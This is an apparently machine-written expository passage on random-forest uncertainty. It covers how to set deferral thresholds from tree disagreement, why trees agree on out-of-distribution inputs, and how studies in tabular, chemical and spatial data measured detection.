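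The simplest way to set the threshold is to hold out some familiar cases and use the 95th percentile of their disagreement scores. The system will then defer about 5% of similar new cases. With 1,000 held-out cases, the true rate typically differs from 5% by about 0.7 percentage points by chance.

Setting the threshold to meet a target error rate requires more data. If the forest answers 950 of the held-out cases and gets 2% of them wrong, the estimate rests on only 19 errors, and the true error rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 3%.

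Setting the threshold with out-of-bag predictions leaves all the data available for training, which can improve accuracy. In *Efficient Venn Predictors Using Random Forests* (Johansson, Löfström and colleagues, 2019), adjusting a forest's probabilities with out-of-bag cases gave more accurate models on every dataset than using a separate set.

However, out-of-bag scores are noisier because they use fewer trees. A random sample of n records, drawn with replacement from n, misses a given record with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is about 0.368 for large n. In a forest of 500 trees, about 184 therefore contribute to a training record's out-of-bag score, while all 500 vote on a new record. If the trees are evenly split, the standard error of the vote share is 3.7 percentage points with 184 votes and 2.2 with 500.

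The extra noise in out-of-bag scores spreads them out, which usually raises the cut-off for the top 5%. New cases have less noisy scores, so fewer than 5% of them may exceed that cut-off. Boström, Linusson and colleagues (2017), in *Accelerating difficulty estimation for conformal regression forests*, found that scores from out-of-bag cases and test cases have different distributions. They corrected this by calculating the variance across trees in the same way for both. Growing more trees also helps, and a forest of about 1,360 trees gives each training case roughly 500 out-of-bag votes.

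Out-of-bag predictions can also make the forest look less accurate than it is. Janitza and Hornung (2018), in *On the overestimation of random forest's out-of-bag error*, found that error was overestimated most with balanced classes, few observations and many features. A threshold set to meet a target error rate would then defer more inputs than necessary.

A designer can't use familiar data to predict how many OOD inputs a threshold will catch. Pires and colleagues tested this on four datasets, using a score based on how common an input's feature values were in the training data. They set the threshold at different percentiles of the training scores. The share of familiar cases the system rejected closely followed the chosen percentile, but the share of OOD inputs it caught varied widely between datasets, and they could not predict it. A designer can measure the catch rate on OOD examples,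 but the next unfamiliar input may be of a different kind.

### A worked example with 10,000 cases

Suppose a system receives 10,000 cases, of which 2% are OOD, and its threshold is set so that it defers 5% of familiar cases and 60% of OOD ones. It defers 490 of the 9,800 familiar cases and 120 of the 200 OOD cases, and answers the other 80 OOD cases. The reviewers receive 610 cases, about one in five of which is OOD.

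The table shows what happens when the share of OOD cases changes but the threshold and the two rates do not.

| OOD share of all cases | Familiar cases deferred | OOD cases deferred | Total deferred | OOD share of deferrals | OOD cases answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 499 | 12 | 511 | 2% | 8 |
| 2% | 490 | 120 | 610 | 20% | 80 |
| 10% | 450 | 600 | 1,050 | 57% | 400 |
| 30% | 350 | 1,800 | 2,150 | 84% | 1,200 |

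At ten minutes per case, the reviewers' work grows from 85 hours in the first row to 102, 175 and 358 in the rows below. When OOD cases are rare, reviewers spend nearly all of that time on familiar ones. Some of this time may still be useful, since the forest may have been wrong about some familiar cases, but a reviewer who finds one OOD case in every 43 may stop looking for them. When OOD cases are common, reviewers see many more of them, but the system also answers many more of them automatically.

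A lower threshold catches more OOD cases but also defers more familiar ones. Suppose it defers 10% of familiar cases and catches 75% of OOD ones. If 2% of 10,000 cases are OOD, reviewers receive 1,130 cases, 520 more than at the higher threshold. Of the extra cases, 30 are OOD, so finding each additional OOD case takes about 17 reviews. Whether the extra reviews are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer causes and how many errors on familiar cases the other 490 reviews prevent.

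### Accuracy-rejection curves

An accuracy-rejection curve shows how a score performs across all thresholds. To draw one, we sort the test cases by score, gradually remove the most uncertain ones, and plot the accuracy on those that remain. Suppose a forest is right on 900 of 1,000 test cases. If the 100 most uncertain cases include 40 of its 100 errors, removing those 100 cases raises the accuracy from 90% to 93.3% (840 out of 900). Removing 100 cases at random would leave it at about 90%, while a score that ranked all 100 errors as the most uncertain cases would raise it to 100%.

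A rising curve shows that the score ranks errors better than chance, but the designer still has to choose the threshold based on the accuracy required or the number of reviews available. The far end of the curve is unreliable because few cases remain there.

Shaker and Hüllermeier (2020) used these curves to test whether a forest's uncertainty scores are useful for abstaining. They trained forests of 50 trees with a maximum depth of 10 on a random 70% of each dataset, tested them on the other 30%, and averaged the curves over 100 repetitions. They published curves for two public datasets, spect and diabetes, and reported very similar results for others.

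For comparison, they trained a small neural network with two layers of 32 neurons for 20 passes through the data. They used DropConnect, which randomly switches off connections between neurons, and left it on during testing. They ran each case through the network 50 times to get 50 predictions, matching the forest's 50 trees.

Accuracy rose as Shaker and Hüllermeier removed more cases, whether they ranked the cases by aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. The forest and the network performed about equally well. The training and test cases came from the same source, so the experiment did not test performance on out-of-distribution inputs.

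Pires and colleagues plotted similar curves with OOD inputs included. They left some classes out of training, took 15% of the test inputs from those classes, and used forests of 50 trees. Almost all the curves rose. They also tried rejecting cases first by a density-based score of their own and then by total uncertainty, which did as well as or better than total uncertainty alone.

The curve on such a mixture can rise even if the forest defers on none of the OOD inputs. The forest is wrong about every case from a missing class, but it also makes errors on familiar cases, and removing only those familiar errors would raise the curve. A designer who wants to know how many OOD inputs get through has to count them separately.

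### Why a guarantee can fail after a shift

Conformal prediction is a method for choosing thresholds with a mathematical guarantee. With 1,000 held-out familiar cases and a 5% limit on the chance that a new familiar case exceeds the threshold, the threshold is the 951st smallest score. The guarantee holds for any distribution of the data, provided the new case is exchangeable with the held-out ones, which means that every ordering of the 1,001 cases is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,001 ranks, and it exceeds the threshold only if it lands in the top 50, which has a chance of just under 5%. *PINE* (2026), a method for shrinking tree ensembles, uses this kind of threshold.

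This guarantee limits how many familiar cases the system defers, but not how many errors it makes. Other conformal methods provide a guarantee about the outcome itself. Boström and colleagues build intervals that contain the true value with a chosen probability, such as 95%, and use the variance across trees to widen them for harder cases. A system could defer when the interval is too wide to be useful.

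Using out-of-bag predictions weakens the proven coverage guarantee. For intervals with a 95% target, *Nested conformal prediction and quantile out-of-bag ensemble methods* (2019) proves only 90% coverage, although the intervals typically reach 95% in practice.

All these guarantees depend on exchangeability, and a shift in the data breaks it. Suppose the threshold in the 10,000-case system keeps the error rate on answered familiar cases at 2%. With 2% OOD cases, the system answers 9,310 familiar cases and gets about 186 wrong. If the OOD cases come from a new class, the 80 it answers are all wrong too, which brings the error rate across all answered cases to 2.8%. At the same threshold, that rate rises to 6.4% with 10% OOD cases and 17% with 30%.

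A change in the relation between features and outcome, such as one caused by the recession in the lender's example, can do even more harm unnoticed. The error rate among answered cases could double while the deferral rate stays at 5%. Conformal forests that also use unlabelled test data can adjust to some changes in the inputs, but not to a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome.

### What to log in service

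To notice a shift, the operators need records from before and after it:

- For every case, the input, its total uncertainty and mutual information, the threshold, the version of the forest, and whether the system answered.
- For every deferred case, the reviewer's decision, the time it took, and whether the case seemed to be of an unfamiliar kind.
- For a random sample of answered cases, a reviewer's independent decision.
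- The true outcome of each case, once known, with its date.

The deferral rate gives the quickest warning that something has changed. At a rate of 5%, 1,000 familiar cases should produce about 50 deferrals, and the number will rarely fall below 36 or rise above 64 by chance. If it reaches 80, somebody should investigate. A daily quota keeps the rate fixed, so operators who use one should track the score at the cut-off instead.

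Reviewers' notes on deferred cases show whether the OOD share of deferrals is growing. If it rises from one in five to more than half, as in the table, OOD cases may have gone from 2% to 10% of all cases. This works only for kinds of input that the threshold catches, so the random sample of answered cases is needed to find the others, and it has to be fairly large. In the original example, 80 of the 9,390 answered cases are OOD. A random sample of 200 has an 18% chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 500 has about a 1% chance.

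The outcomes that would reveal a change like the recession arrive late and are incomplete. A loan may take years to default, and the lender never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. The lender can shorten the delay by also logging early signs of trouble, such as a missed first payment.

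## Why the trees can agree on an unfamiliar input

A threshold on disagreement catches an unfamiliar input only if the trees disagree about it. Malinin, Prokhorenkova and Ustimenko (2020), in *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles*, note that models which fit the same training data can make different predictions on inputs far from that data. But the way trees choose their splits often makes them agree on such inputs.

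### Beyond the edge of the training data

To split on a numerical feature, the algorithm sorts the training values and tries thresholds between neighbouring ones, usually at the midpoint (*Understanding Random Forests*, 2014). No threshold can therefore lie above the largest training value or below the smallest, so the outermost leaves extend without limit.

Suppose we train a forest on eleven cases, with x taking each integer value from 0 to 10 and y = x, and let every tree grow fully. The highest threshold any tree can have is 9.5, so every input above 9.5 lands in each tree's last leaf, which predicts the largest value in that tree's bagged sample. About 65% of the trees predict 10, 24% predict 9, and the rest predict 8 or less.

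Now we ask about x = 1,000. Each tree returns exactly what it returned at x = 10. If y = x still holds out there, the forest's predictions look like this:

| Input x | Forest's average | Standard deviation across trees | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 | 0.64 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.80 | 990.5 |

The spread at x = 1,000 is the same as at the edge of the data and only a little higher than in the middle. More training data can weaken the warning. With 101 cases between 0 and 10, the standard deviation at x = 1,000 falls to about 0.1, while the error stays at about 990.

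With several features, the same applies to each one separately. Replacing any value beyond the training range with the nearest training extreme leaves the input's path through every tree unchanged. An applicant who earns ten million gets the same predictions and scores as an otherwise identical applicant who earns as much as the highest earner in the training data. If the data near that extreme are sparse or noisy, the trees may disagree about both applicants. The score can therefore be high beyond the training range, but it doesn't rise as the value moves farther out.

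A forest's predictions can stop changing well before an input reaches the edge of the training data. *Beyond the exoplanet mass-radius relation* (2019) used a forest to predict the radii of planets around other stars, and varied one input at a time. For the planet GJ 357 b, the predicted radius stayed constant for every stellar mass above 1.6 times the Sun's. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis tested a forest on buildings in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026). It predicted the same heating load at 40% glazing as it had learned at 25%.

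This matters most where the outcome follows a trend. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) gives the example of forecasting next year's corn yields from earlier years, where a forest can never predict a record harvest. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski, 2026) adds that such predictions often become overconfident when the data shift.

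In classification, the outermost leaves return fixed class shares. If the highest earners in the lender's table all repaid, every tree gives an even higher earner a repayment chance close to 1, so total uncertainty and mutual information are both close to zero. Dey, LeVine and colleagues (2022), in *Deep discriminative to kernel generative modeling*, argue that a model should instead return the overall class shares when an input is far outside the data. If 80% of past applicants repaid, the model would give such an applicant an 80% chance of repayment.

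Gaps inside the training range cause a similar problem. Where data are sparse, the thresholds of many trees can fall at the same midpoint, according to *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020). Suppose the lender has many applicants who earn up to 40,000 and many who earn 100,000 or more, but nobody in between. Trees that split on income in this gap will put the boundary near 70,000. Someone earning 60,000 then gets the prediction for people on 40,000, and someone earning 80,000 gets the prediction for people on 100,000. The exact midpoint depends on which applicants are in each tree's sample, so the boundary varies slightly between trees, but this causes disagreement only for incomes close to 70,000.

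### New combinations, new classes and changes the trees miss

Tree disagreement is most likely to flag an unfamiliar input when the input combines familiar values in a new way. Suppose every past applicant with a high income had little debt and repaid, while those with a low income all defaulted and nearly all had heavy debts. For a new applicant with a high income and heavy debts, a tree that splits on income first predicts repayment, while a tree that splits on debt first predicts default.

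If each split can use only one randomly drawn feature, about half the trees start with each feature, and the mutual information is close to its maximum of 1 bit. If both features are available at each split, nearly every tree starts with income, which separates the groups slightly better. The trees then agree in predicting repayment, and the mutual information is close to zero. Only this training setting differs between the two cases, since the training data and the applicant are the same.

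The choice of columns also affects how much the trees disagree. If the table had nine measures of income and one of debt, and each split could use only one column picked at random, about 90% of the trees would split first on income. The mutual information would be 0.47 bits, even if the extra income columns added no information about the applicant.

Trees classify a case from a new class by its measurements, so they may agree or disagree on it. A loan application under a stolen identity may look just like those of the lender's best customers, so every tree predicts repayment. Different trees may assign a tumour of an unlisted type to different classes, which makes the spread high. If the tumour instead reaches leaves that each contain a mixture of classes, the trees can agree on an uncertain prediction, which raises the aleatoric score but not the epistemic one.

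*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) suggests that mixed leaves explain why epistemic scores were not always best at detecting unfamiliar inputs in its tests. Those tests used ensembles of gradient-boosted models, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The same problem can occur in a random forest with large leaves, so a system that uses only mutual information could miss a new class that total uncertainty would catch.

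As with the lender's recession, a change in how the features relate to the outcome doesn't alter the spread for a given input. One dataset used by Lawal and colleagues comes from a cheap air-quality sensor that stood beside an accurate one on an Italian road. They trained models on readings from before December and tested them on later ones. On any single feature, at most 1.6% of the later readings fell outside the earlier range, but winter weather and the sensor's ageing had changed how its signal related to the carbon monoxide level.

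Changing a feature that no tree uses changes neither the forest's prediction nor the spread across trees, because an input affects a tree's prediction only by determining which training cases share its leaf. This is harmless if the feature has no bearing on the outcome, as Lu and Ishwaran point out is true of some unusual features. But a feature can also go unused because it never varied in the training data. If a lender has worked in a single country, the "country" column has the same value for everyone and no tree can split on it. A new applicant who lives abroad will then get the same prediction and spread as an otherwise identical domestic applicant, even if repayment works quite differently abroad.

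### Why the spread leaves out shared errors

Tree disagreement has a more general limit, which applies to familiar inputs too. Suppose we repeatedly collect new training data, grow a forest each time, and record its trees' predictions for one fixed input. Let σ² be the variance of a single tree's prediction over these repetitions, and ρ the correlation between the predictions of two trees in the same forest. When ρ is close to 1, the trees in a forest are all too high in one repetition and all too low in another.

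The expected squared difference between two trees in the same forest is 2σ² − 2ρσ². The variance across the trees, calculated by dividing by the number of trees minus one, equals half the average squared difference over all pairs. Therefore:

expected spread = (1 − ρ)σ²

The variance of the forest's average follows from adding up the variances of the B trees and the covariances between them, then dividing by B²:

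variance of the average = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B

With σ² = 1 and 100 trees, the two quantities move in opposite directions:

| Correlation ρ | Expected spread | Variance of the forest's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.109 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.505 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.901 |

From the first row to the last, the spread shrinks to a ninth, while the forest's prediction becomes about eight times as variable. The prediction in the last row is therefore less reliable than the one in the first, despite its lower spread.

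This happens because averaging removes the variation between trees from the forest's error, as Breiman argued in 1996. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) treats diversity among the members as a separate term in the expected error. For squared error, this term is subtracted from the rest. In the first row, dividing by 100 instead of 99 gives a spread of 0.891, and 1 − 0.891 is exactly the remaining 0.109.

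Neither formula includes bias, the gap between the truth and the forest's average prediction over all the repetitions. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) point out in *When do Random Forests work?* that a forest has the same bias as each of its trees. Adding trees therefore doesn't reduce it. At x = 1,000 in the earlier example, the squared bias is about 981,000 and the variance across the trees is 0.64.

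Making the trees more random can even increase the bias. Revelas and colleagues found that feature subsampling could do this in simulations where some inputs had extreme values and the relationship was nonlinear. Near those extreme values, the trees may disagree more and still share a larger error.

### Where the correlation comes from

*Random Forests as Statistical Procedures* (O'Connell, 2026) splits the variance of a single tree's prediction into two parts, keeping the training inputs fixed and letting the outcomes and the random choices in tree-building vary. The first part is the expected spread of the trees in a forest. The second is the covariance between trees, whose size we can't infer from the spread. O'Connell calls this covariance the covariance floor because the forest's variance can't fall below it, however many trees we add.

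The floor also means that dividing the spread by the number of trees does not give the variance of their average, because that formula is valid only if the trees are uncorrelated. O'Connell warns that intervals built this way are too narrow and get worse as the forest grows. For a predicted probability, the interval eventually shrinks to a single point.

Trees are correlated partly because they share training cases. With bagging, two trees both train on a given case about 40% of the time. If that case has an unusually high outcome by chance, it can push both trees' predictions up.

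The trees are also correlated because they learn the same patterns. Even two trees trained on separate cases tend to split on the same features at similar thresholds, since the same splits work well throughout the population. O'Connell considers this the more fundamental cause. Training each tree on its own share of the data would therefore not make their agreement independent evidence that they are right.

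*Exogenous Randomness Empowering Random Forests* (2024) links the correlation to the number of splits two trees share. In its simplified model, a tree's variance doubles with each split on the path to the leaf, while the forest's variance doubles only with each split both trees share. Suppose one tree splits four times on income and twice on debt, and another splits twice on income and four times on debt. They share two splits on each feature, or four of six. The forest's variance is then roughly a quarter of a single tree's, because 2⁴ is a quarter of 2⁶.

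Feature subsampling lowers the correlation by making shared splits less likely. If each split draws q of the p features at random, two trees share an average of q²/p candidate features at the same split. For the spam filter with 57 features, that average is 0.44 when each split draws five features and 57 when each split considers all of them.

Larger leaves and shallower trees have the opposite effect, according to O'Connell, because different trees are more likely to end up with the same coarse divisions. So although larger leaves help separate noise from missing knowledge, they also make the trees more alike.

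*Confidence Intervals for Random Forests* measured these effects on California house prices, a dataset with eight features. As the number of features each split could choose from rose from one to eight, the variance of single trees fell and the correlation between them increased. Both changes reduce the spread of the trees' predictions. But the estimated variance of the forest's average was lowest with four features, so going from four to eight would make the trees agree more while making the forest's answer less stable.

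The spread therefore depends on both the data and how much randomness the designer puts into training, so changing the number of features per split requires a new threshold.

### Estimating the effect of new training data

The jackknife and the infinitesimal jackknife estimate how much the forest's average would vary with new training data, which the spread of the trees' predictions leaves out when the trees are correlated.

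The infinitesimal jackknife uses the fact that bagging includes some cases several times and others not at all. For each training case i, we count how often it appears in each tree's sample, N, and calculate the covariance across trees between that count and the tree's prediction, t(x). We then add up the squares:

estimated variance = Σ Cov(Nᵢ, t(x))²

A case contributes a lot to the sum if trees with more copies of it tend to predict higher or lower than the others. With a limited number of trees, chance covariances inflate the sum, so it needs the same correction as the jackknife but without the factor of 1.7. The jackknife also needs about 1.7 times as many trees for the same precision.

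The jackknife tends to overestimate the variance, while the infinitesimal jackknife can underestimate it. On a prostate cancer dataset they gave 0.093 and 0.067, and *Confidence Intervals for Random Forests* suggests that the midpoint, 0.08, is probably closer to the truth.

These estimates can help identify cases that don't fit neatly with the training data. In a forest that predicted the fuel economy of cars, the prediction for the 1982 Dodge Rampage had an unusually large standard error of 2 miles per gallon. The Rampage is a cross between a car and a truck, which may have made it hard to group with either. The prediction was almost exactly right, so deferring it would have used a reviewer's time without correcting an error.

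A poor prediction can also have a small standard error. The spam filter with five features per split had small standard errors, but it often gave middling probabilities to e-mails that a forest with 19 features per split classified the same way with more confidence. The data had enough information for a clearer answer, and the five-feature forest consistently failed to use it.

Both estimators, like the spread, stay the same as an input moves farther beyond the edge of the data. They use only the trees' predictions, which are the same at x = 1,000 as at x = 10, and the contents of the trees' samples, which don't depend on the new input. For the forest trained on eleven cases, with an unlimited number of trees, the jackknife gives a standard error of 0.93 at both inputs and the infinitesimal jackknife gives 0.55.

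Better estimation would not fix this, because the forest's answer is stable. Another forest trained on new data between 0 and 10 would also predict about 10 at x = 1,000. *Progression* (2024) plots 50 forests, each trained on a fresh sample of 1,000 cases, and they predict constants outside the data.

O'Connell's method estimates the covariance floor by simulation. It generates new outcomes for the existing training inputs, trains two forests on each simulated dataset, and measures how the two forests' predictions vary together. The average estimate was above the true floor in all 36 simulated settings with numerical outcomes, and overestimating is the safer error. But the test inputs were training inputs with a little noise added, so the result doesn't show how well the method works far from the training data. At x = 1,000, the retrained forests would also repeat their predictions from the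 edge of the training data.

A system can recognise x = 1,000 as unfamiliar only by comparing the input itself with the training data. Mondrian forests, for example, take into account how far an input lies outside the range of the training cases in each box.

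## How well tree disagreement detects out-of-distribution inputs in tests

Test results for tree disagreement range from near-perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs to no better than guessing, depending largely on how the testers produced those inputs. The best results come from Malinin and colleagues, who mainly studied gradient-boosted models and then repeated their tests with random forests.

### Gaps in synthetic data

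They first created a dataset with deliberate gaps. Each case had two categorical features with nine possible values each, which makes a grid of 81 cells. They left a heart-shaped group of cells empty and generated 1,000 training cases for every other cell. Then they trained ten boosted models of 1,000 trees each, adding random noise during training so that the models would differ.

Disagreement between the ten models identified the heart perfectly. Total uncertainty didn't, because the data didn't determine how much noise the models should predict inside it. The heart is a favourable case for disagreement because its cells are new combinations of familiar values.

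The second dataset had two continuous features and three classes arranged in a spiral. Disagreement still separated the regions without data from the borders between classes, but less cleanly. The models' thresholds differed slightly near each border, so the models also disagreed about some familiar inputs. Outside the spiral, they extended their predictions from its edge.

### Rows borrowed from other datasets

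Malinin and colleagues then tested on real tables. They had no natural OOD cases for these, so they used rows from an unrelated dataset, which described songs for most tables and medical scans for four. They rescaled the numbers using the mean and variance of the original table's training data, put them in that table's columns, and filled categorical columns with random categories. A good score should rank these rows above the table's own test cases.

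The random forests had trees with a maximum depth of 10. The tests compared the predictions of whole forests, or of ten blocks of 100 trees from one large forest, rather than of single trees. This matters little for numerical outcomes, because comparing blocks shrinks the variance by about the same factor for every input. The ranking of inputs should therefore be similar, although ten blocks give a noisier estimate. For classes, the relation between block and single-tree disagreement is looser, so the results are only a rough guide to how well mutual information across single trees would perform.

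The table gives the results of separately trained forests on the eight classification datasets. The OOD detection score is the AUROC in percent, so 50 is equivalent to random guessing. Error ranking is scored so that 0 is a random order and 100 is a perfect one.

| Dataset | OOD detection, mutual information | OOD detection, total uncertainty | Error ranking, mutual information | Error ranking, total uncertainty |
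|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 87 | 58 | 22 | 70 |
| Amazon | 53 | 49 | 52 | 64 |
| Click | 80 | 71 | 21 | 37 |
| Internet | 79 | 72 | 36 | 68 |
| KDD-Appetency | 98 | 81 | 34 | 56 |
| KDD-Churn | 94 | 78 | 9 | 39 |
| KDD-Upselling | 92 | 72 | 44 | 66 |
| Kick | 89 | 63 | 29 | 38 |

On all eight datasets, mutual information was better than total uncertainty at finding borrowed rows but worse at finding errors. On Adult, which contains census records, a system that used only mutual information would withhold predictions for many of the borrowed rows but for few of the census records it got wrong.

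The same conflict appears with neural networks. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026), mutual information was the worst of three scores at ranking errors. The boosted trees in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* were a partial exception, since their epistemic score was not always the best at detecting OOD inputs.

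On the nine regression datasets, Malinin and colleagues used the variance between forests to detect out-of-distribution inputs. The AUROC was 100% on Energy, 92% on Protein, 80% on Concrete, and between 65% and 76% on four others. It was 52% on Yacht and 48% on Kin8nm. The median across all 17 datasets was 80%.

An AUROC of 80% sounds better than it is for a system that can defer only a few familiar cases. Suppose the scores of familiar and OOD inputs both follow bell curves of the same width, and the threshold defers 5% of familiar inputs. The share of OOD inputs it catches is then:

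| AUROC | OOD inputs caught |
|---|---|
| 60% | 10% |
| 80% | 32% |
| 87% | 48% |
| 91% | 60% |
| 98% | 90% |

Real scores can have other shapes, so a designer should measure the catch rate directly. Still, the example with 10,000 cases assumed that the threshold catches 60% of OOD inputs, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 91%. The forests reached that AUROC on five of the 17 datasets.

### Why the forests failed on three datasets

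On Amazon, the way the forests handled categories may have hidden the difference between ordinary and out-of-distribution rows. Malinin and colleagues replaced each category with the average outcome of other training cases in that category. Categories with similar outcomes therefore get nearly the same value, so a random mixture of categories can resemble an ordinary row. Boosted models, which processed the categories differently, reached an AUROC of up to 88% on the same task.

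For numerical columns, the result depends heavily on where the borrowed values fall. If they lie beyond the training range, the test only measures whether trees disagree more at the edges of the data than in the middle. This is true of only some datasets, and those give a high AUROC. This could explain the results on Kin8nm, where separately trained boosted models also scored only 45%. Yacht has just 308 rows, so its result may be partly due to chance.

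### Members that share most of their trees

Malinin and colleagues also tried to save computing time by taking ten members from a single boosted model. Each member was the model at a different stage of training, with 50 more trees than the one before. Because all ten shared at least the first 500 trees, their predictions were strongly correlated.

These members detected fewer borrowed rows than ten separately trained boosted models on nearly every dataset:

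| Dataset | Ten separate models | Ten stages of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 89 | 85 |
| KDD-Appetency | 91 | 93 |
| KDD-Upselling | 97 | 78 |
| Concrete | 92 | 56 |
| Energy | 100 | 32 |

An AUROC of 32% is worse than guessing. The borrowed rows tended to get lower disagreement scores than the familiar ones, so a system that deferred when disagreement was high would have tended to defer the familiar rows and keep the borrowed ones.

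Random forests don't have this problem, because no tree depends on an earlier one. Ten blocks of trees from one forest performed within two percentage points of separately trained forests on every classification dataset.

### Predicting the properties of new molecules

Chemists have studied tree disagreement for years because their models often have to predict the properties of molecules quite different from those they were trained on. In *Using random forest to model the domain applicability of another random forest*, Sheridan (2013) trained one forest to predict the biological activity of molecules and a second to predict the size of the first one's errors. The second forest could use seven measures of reliability, including TREE_SD, the standard deviation of the predictions across the first forest's trees, and the predicted activity itself.

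On ten large and varied datasets, those two measures provided almost all the useful information wherever the errors were predictable. This is good evidence for tree disagreement. TREE_SD also doesn't require comparing each new molecule with the training molecules, which can be slow. But the result is about predicting errors, not detecting out-of-distribution inputs. The second forest had to learn from molecules whose true activity was known, so it may not work for molecules unlike any of those.

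In *The Relative Importance of Domain Applicability Metrics for Estimating Prediction Errors* (2015), Sheridan later found that the result depends on how varied the training data is. When the training molecules came from a single chemical series, TREE_SD explained less of the error, and similarity to the closest training molecule became more important. Sheridan recommended adding that similarity once the average similarity between pairs of training molecules reached 0.5 on the scale he used.

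Liu and Wallqvist (2019), in *Molecular Similarity-Based Domain Applicability Metric Efficiently Identifies Out-of-Domain Compounds*, found a more serious problem when they measured the variance of an ensemble's melting point predictions. For most molecules, the variance rose as similarity to the training molecules fell, but it fell again for molecules with little or no similarity. This could happen if the models extend the same predictions beyond the data.

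Deferring whenever such a score exceeds a threshold would exclude moderately unusual molecules but still allow predictions for some of the strangest ones. The strangest molecules can score as low as familiar ones, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also defer familiar molecules.

Liu and Wallqvist then tested random forests on four other datasets of molecular properties. They split each dataset roughly two to one into training and test molecules, deliberately placing a small share of the test molecules outside the range of the training set. For those molecules, a measure based on similarity to all the training molecules identified unreliable predictions significantly better than the variance did. For the other test molecules, the variance was slightly but consistently better.

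This fits with Sheridan's finding that TREE_SD works well on varied datasets. Within the range of the training data, trees disagree where the outcome changes quickly or the data are sparse, which similarity alone can miss. Agreement among trees is much less informative outside that range.

Similarity measures can also fail. On the Ames data, which record whether chemicals cause mutations in bacteria, *Efficiency of different measures for defining the applicability domain of classification models* (2017) found that a random forest's own confidence worked better than two measures of how novel a molecule was. When *Predicting Micropollutant Removal in Wastewater Treatment Based on Molecular Structure* (2025) removed the 75% of molecules least similar to their nearest training molecule, the typical error fell only from 0.67 to 0.60. Neither score can safely replace the other without a test on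 the molecules in question.

### Spread in regions without training data

In their 2016 comparison, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues examined how the spread changes outside the training data. They used a dataset with two features so they could plot the training cases, then placed two groups of test cases in regions with no training cases, one group closer to the training data than the other. Their standard random forest had 25 trees with at least five training cases per leaf, and they used the variance across trees as its uncertainty.

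The random forest's variance was low even in regions with no training cases. Extremely randomised trees, a type of forest that chooses its split thresholds at random, were less overconfident, but their variance changed erratically from place to place. The distance-aware Mondrian forest became steadily less certain farther from the training data. The three methods had similar average errors, so comparing their accuracy would not reveal these differences in uncertainty.

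They also predicted flight delays from eight features, such as departure time and distance. Each forest had ten trees and learned from the earliest flights, and the test cases were the next 100,000 flights. For every prediction, they used the variance to build a 90% interval, which should contain the actual delay nine times out of ten. The intervals did this for the following shares of test flights:

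| Training flights | Random forest | Extremely randomised trees | Mondrian forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700,000 | 83% | 72% | 90% |
| 2 million | 86% | 74% | 91% |
| 5 million | 80% | 72% | 83% |

More data didn't make the random forest's intervals more reliable. With five million training flights, its typical error was 39.5. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues shuffled the flights before splitting them into training and test sets, the typical errors of all the forests fell to between 31 and 34, so delays had changed over time in ways the earlier flights didn't capture. The Mondrian forest's intervals were also too narrow on the largest dataset, so taking distance into account didn't fully protect it from a natural change.

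Unfamiliar flights only partly explain the missed delays. The standard forests' intervals left out the variation between flights in the same leaf, so they would probably have been too narrow even without a change over time. The flight figures are therefore better evidence against using the spread to measure total uncertainty than against using it to detect OOD inputs.

Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space*, trained a forest of 500 trees on sample locations in Europe, predicted the outcome across the rest of the map, and compared the standard deviation across trees with the true error. The two showed very different spatial patterns. An index of how much each location differed from the training locations matched the error much better, with a correlation of 0.71. This was a single case study, but it tested how well each measure predicts where the model will be wrong, which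 is what matters in deployment.

Forests do better in some tests. In *Modelling magnetic material properties with uncertainty-aware neural networks*, the spread across 200 forests was larger where there were fewer training data. But sparse data are an easier test than no data, because each tree's sample includes different cases from a sparse region, which can make the trees' predictions differ. An empty region has no cases to produce this disagreement. *Multivariate Uncertainty Quantification with Tomographic Quantile Forests* (2025) calls trees "poor extrapolators by construction" and proposes its own tree-based method mainly for aleatoric uncertainty.

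### What artificial test inputs leave out

A row borrowed from a dataset about songs is unlike most of the unfamiliar cases that a lender or hospital will receive. Its values have no sensible relation to one another, and those in categorical columns are picked at random. A real applicant from a new country still has an age, income and debt that fit together in roughly the usual way. Detecting the borrowed row is good evidence that a score responds to gross errors, such as a file with its columns in the wrong order, but weak evidence that it will detect an applicant like this.

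The failures on borrowed rows (48% and 52%) should carry more weight with a designer than the 98% success. If a score doesn't separate songs from ordinary records, there is little reason to trust it with subtler differences.

Even a realistic test can make a disagreement score look more useful than it is if it pools familiar and unfamiliar cases, which is another reason to calculate the results for each group separately. If all the unfamiliar cases have high disagreement and large errors, disagreement and error will be strongly correlated across the pooled data. But if the two are unrelated among the familiar cases, the score won't help decide which of those to defer. *Structure-Preserving Excess Gibbs Learning for Multicomponent Phase Equilibria* (2026) found that, in simulated chemical mixtures, ensemble disagreement tracked error well over the pooled data but only weakly among cases within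 the training range. On the pooled data, a simple measure of temperature distance did better than disagreement.

A method that detects out-of-distribution inputs well may not be as good at deciding when to abstain. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) ranked fifteen methods for neural networks on several tasks. An ensemble of separately trained networks came second at detecting inputs far from the training data but sixth at abstaining on wrong classifications.

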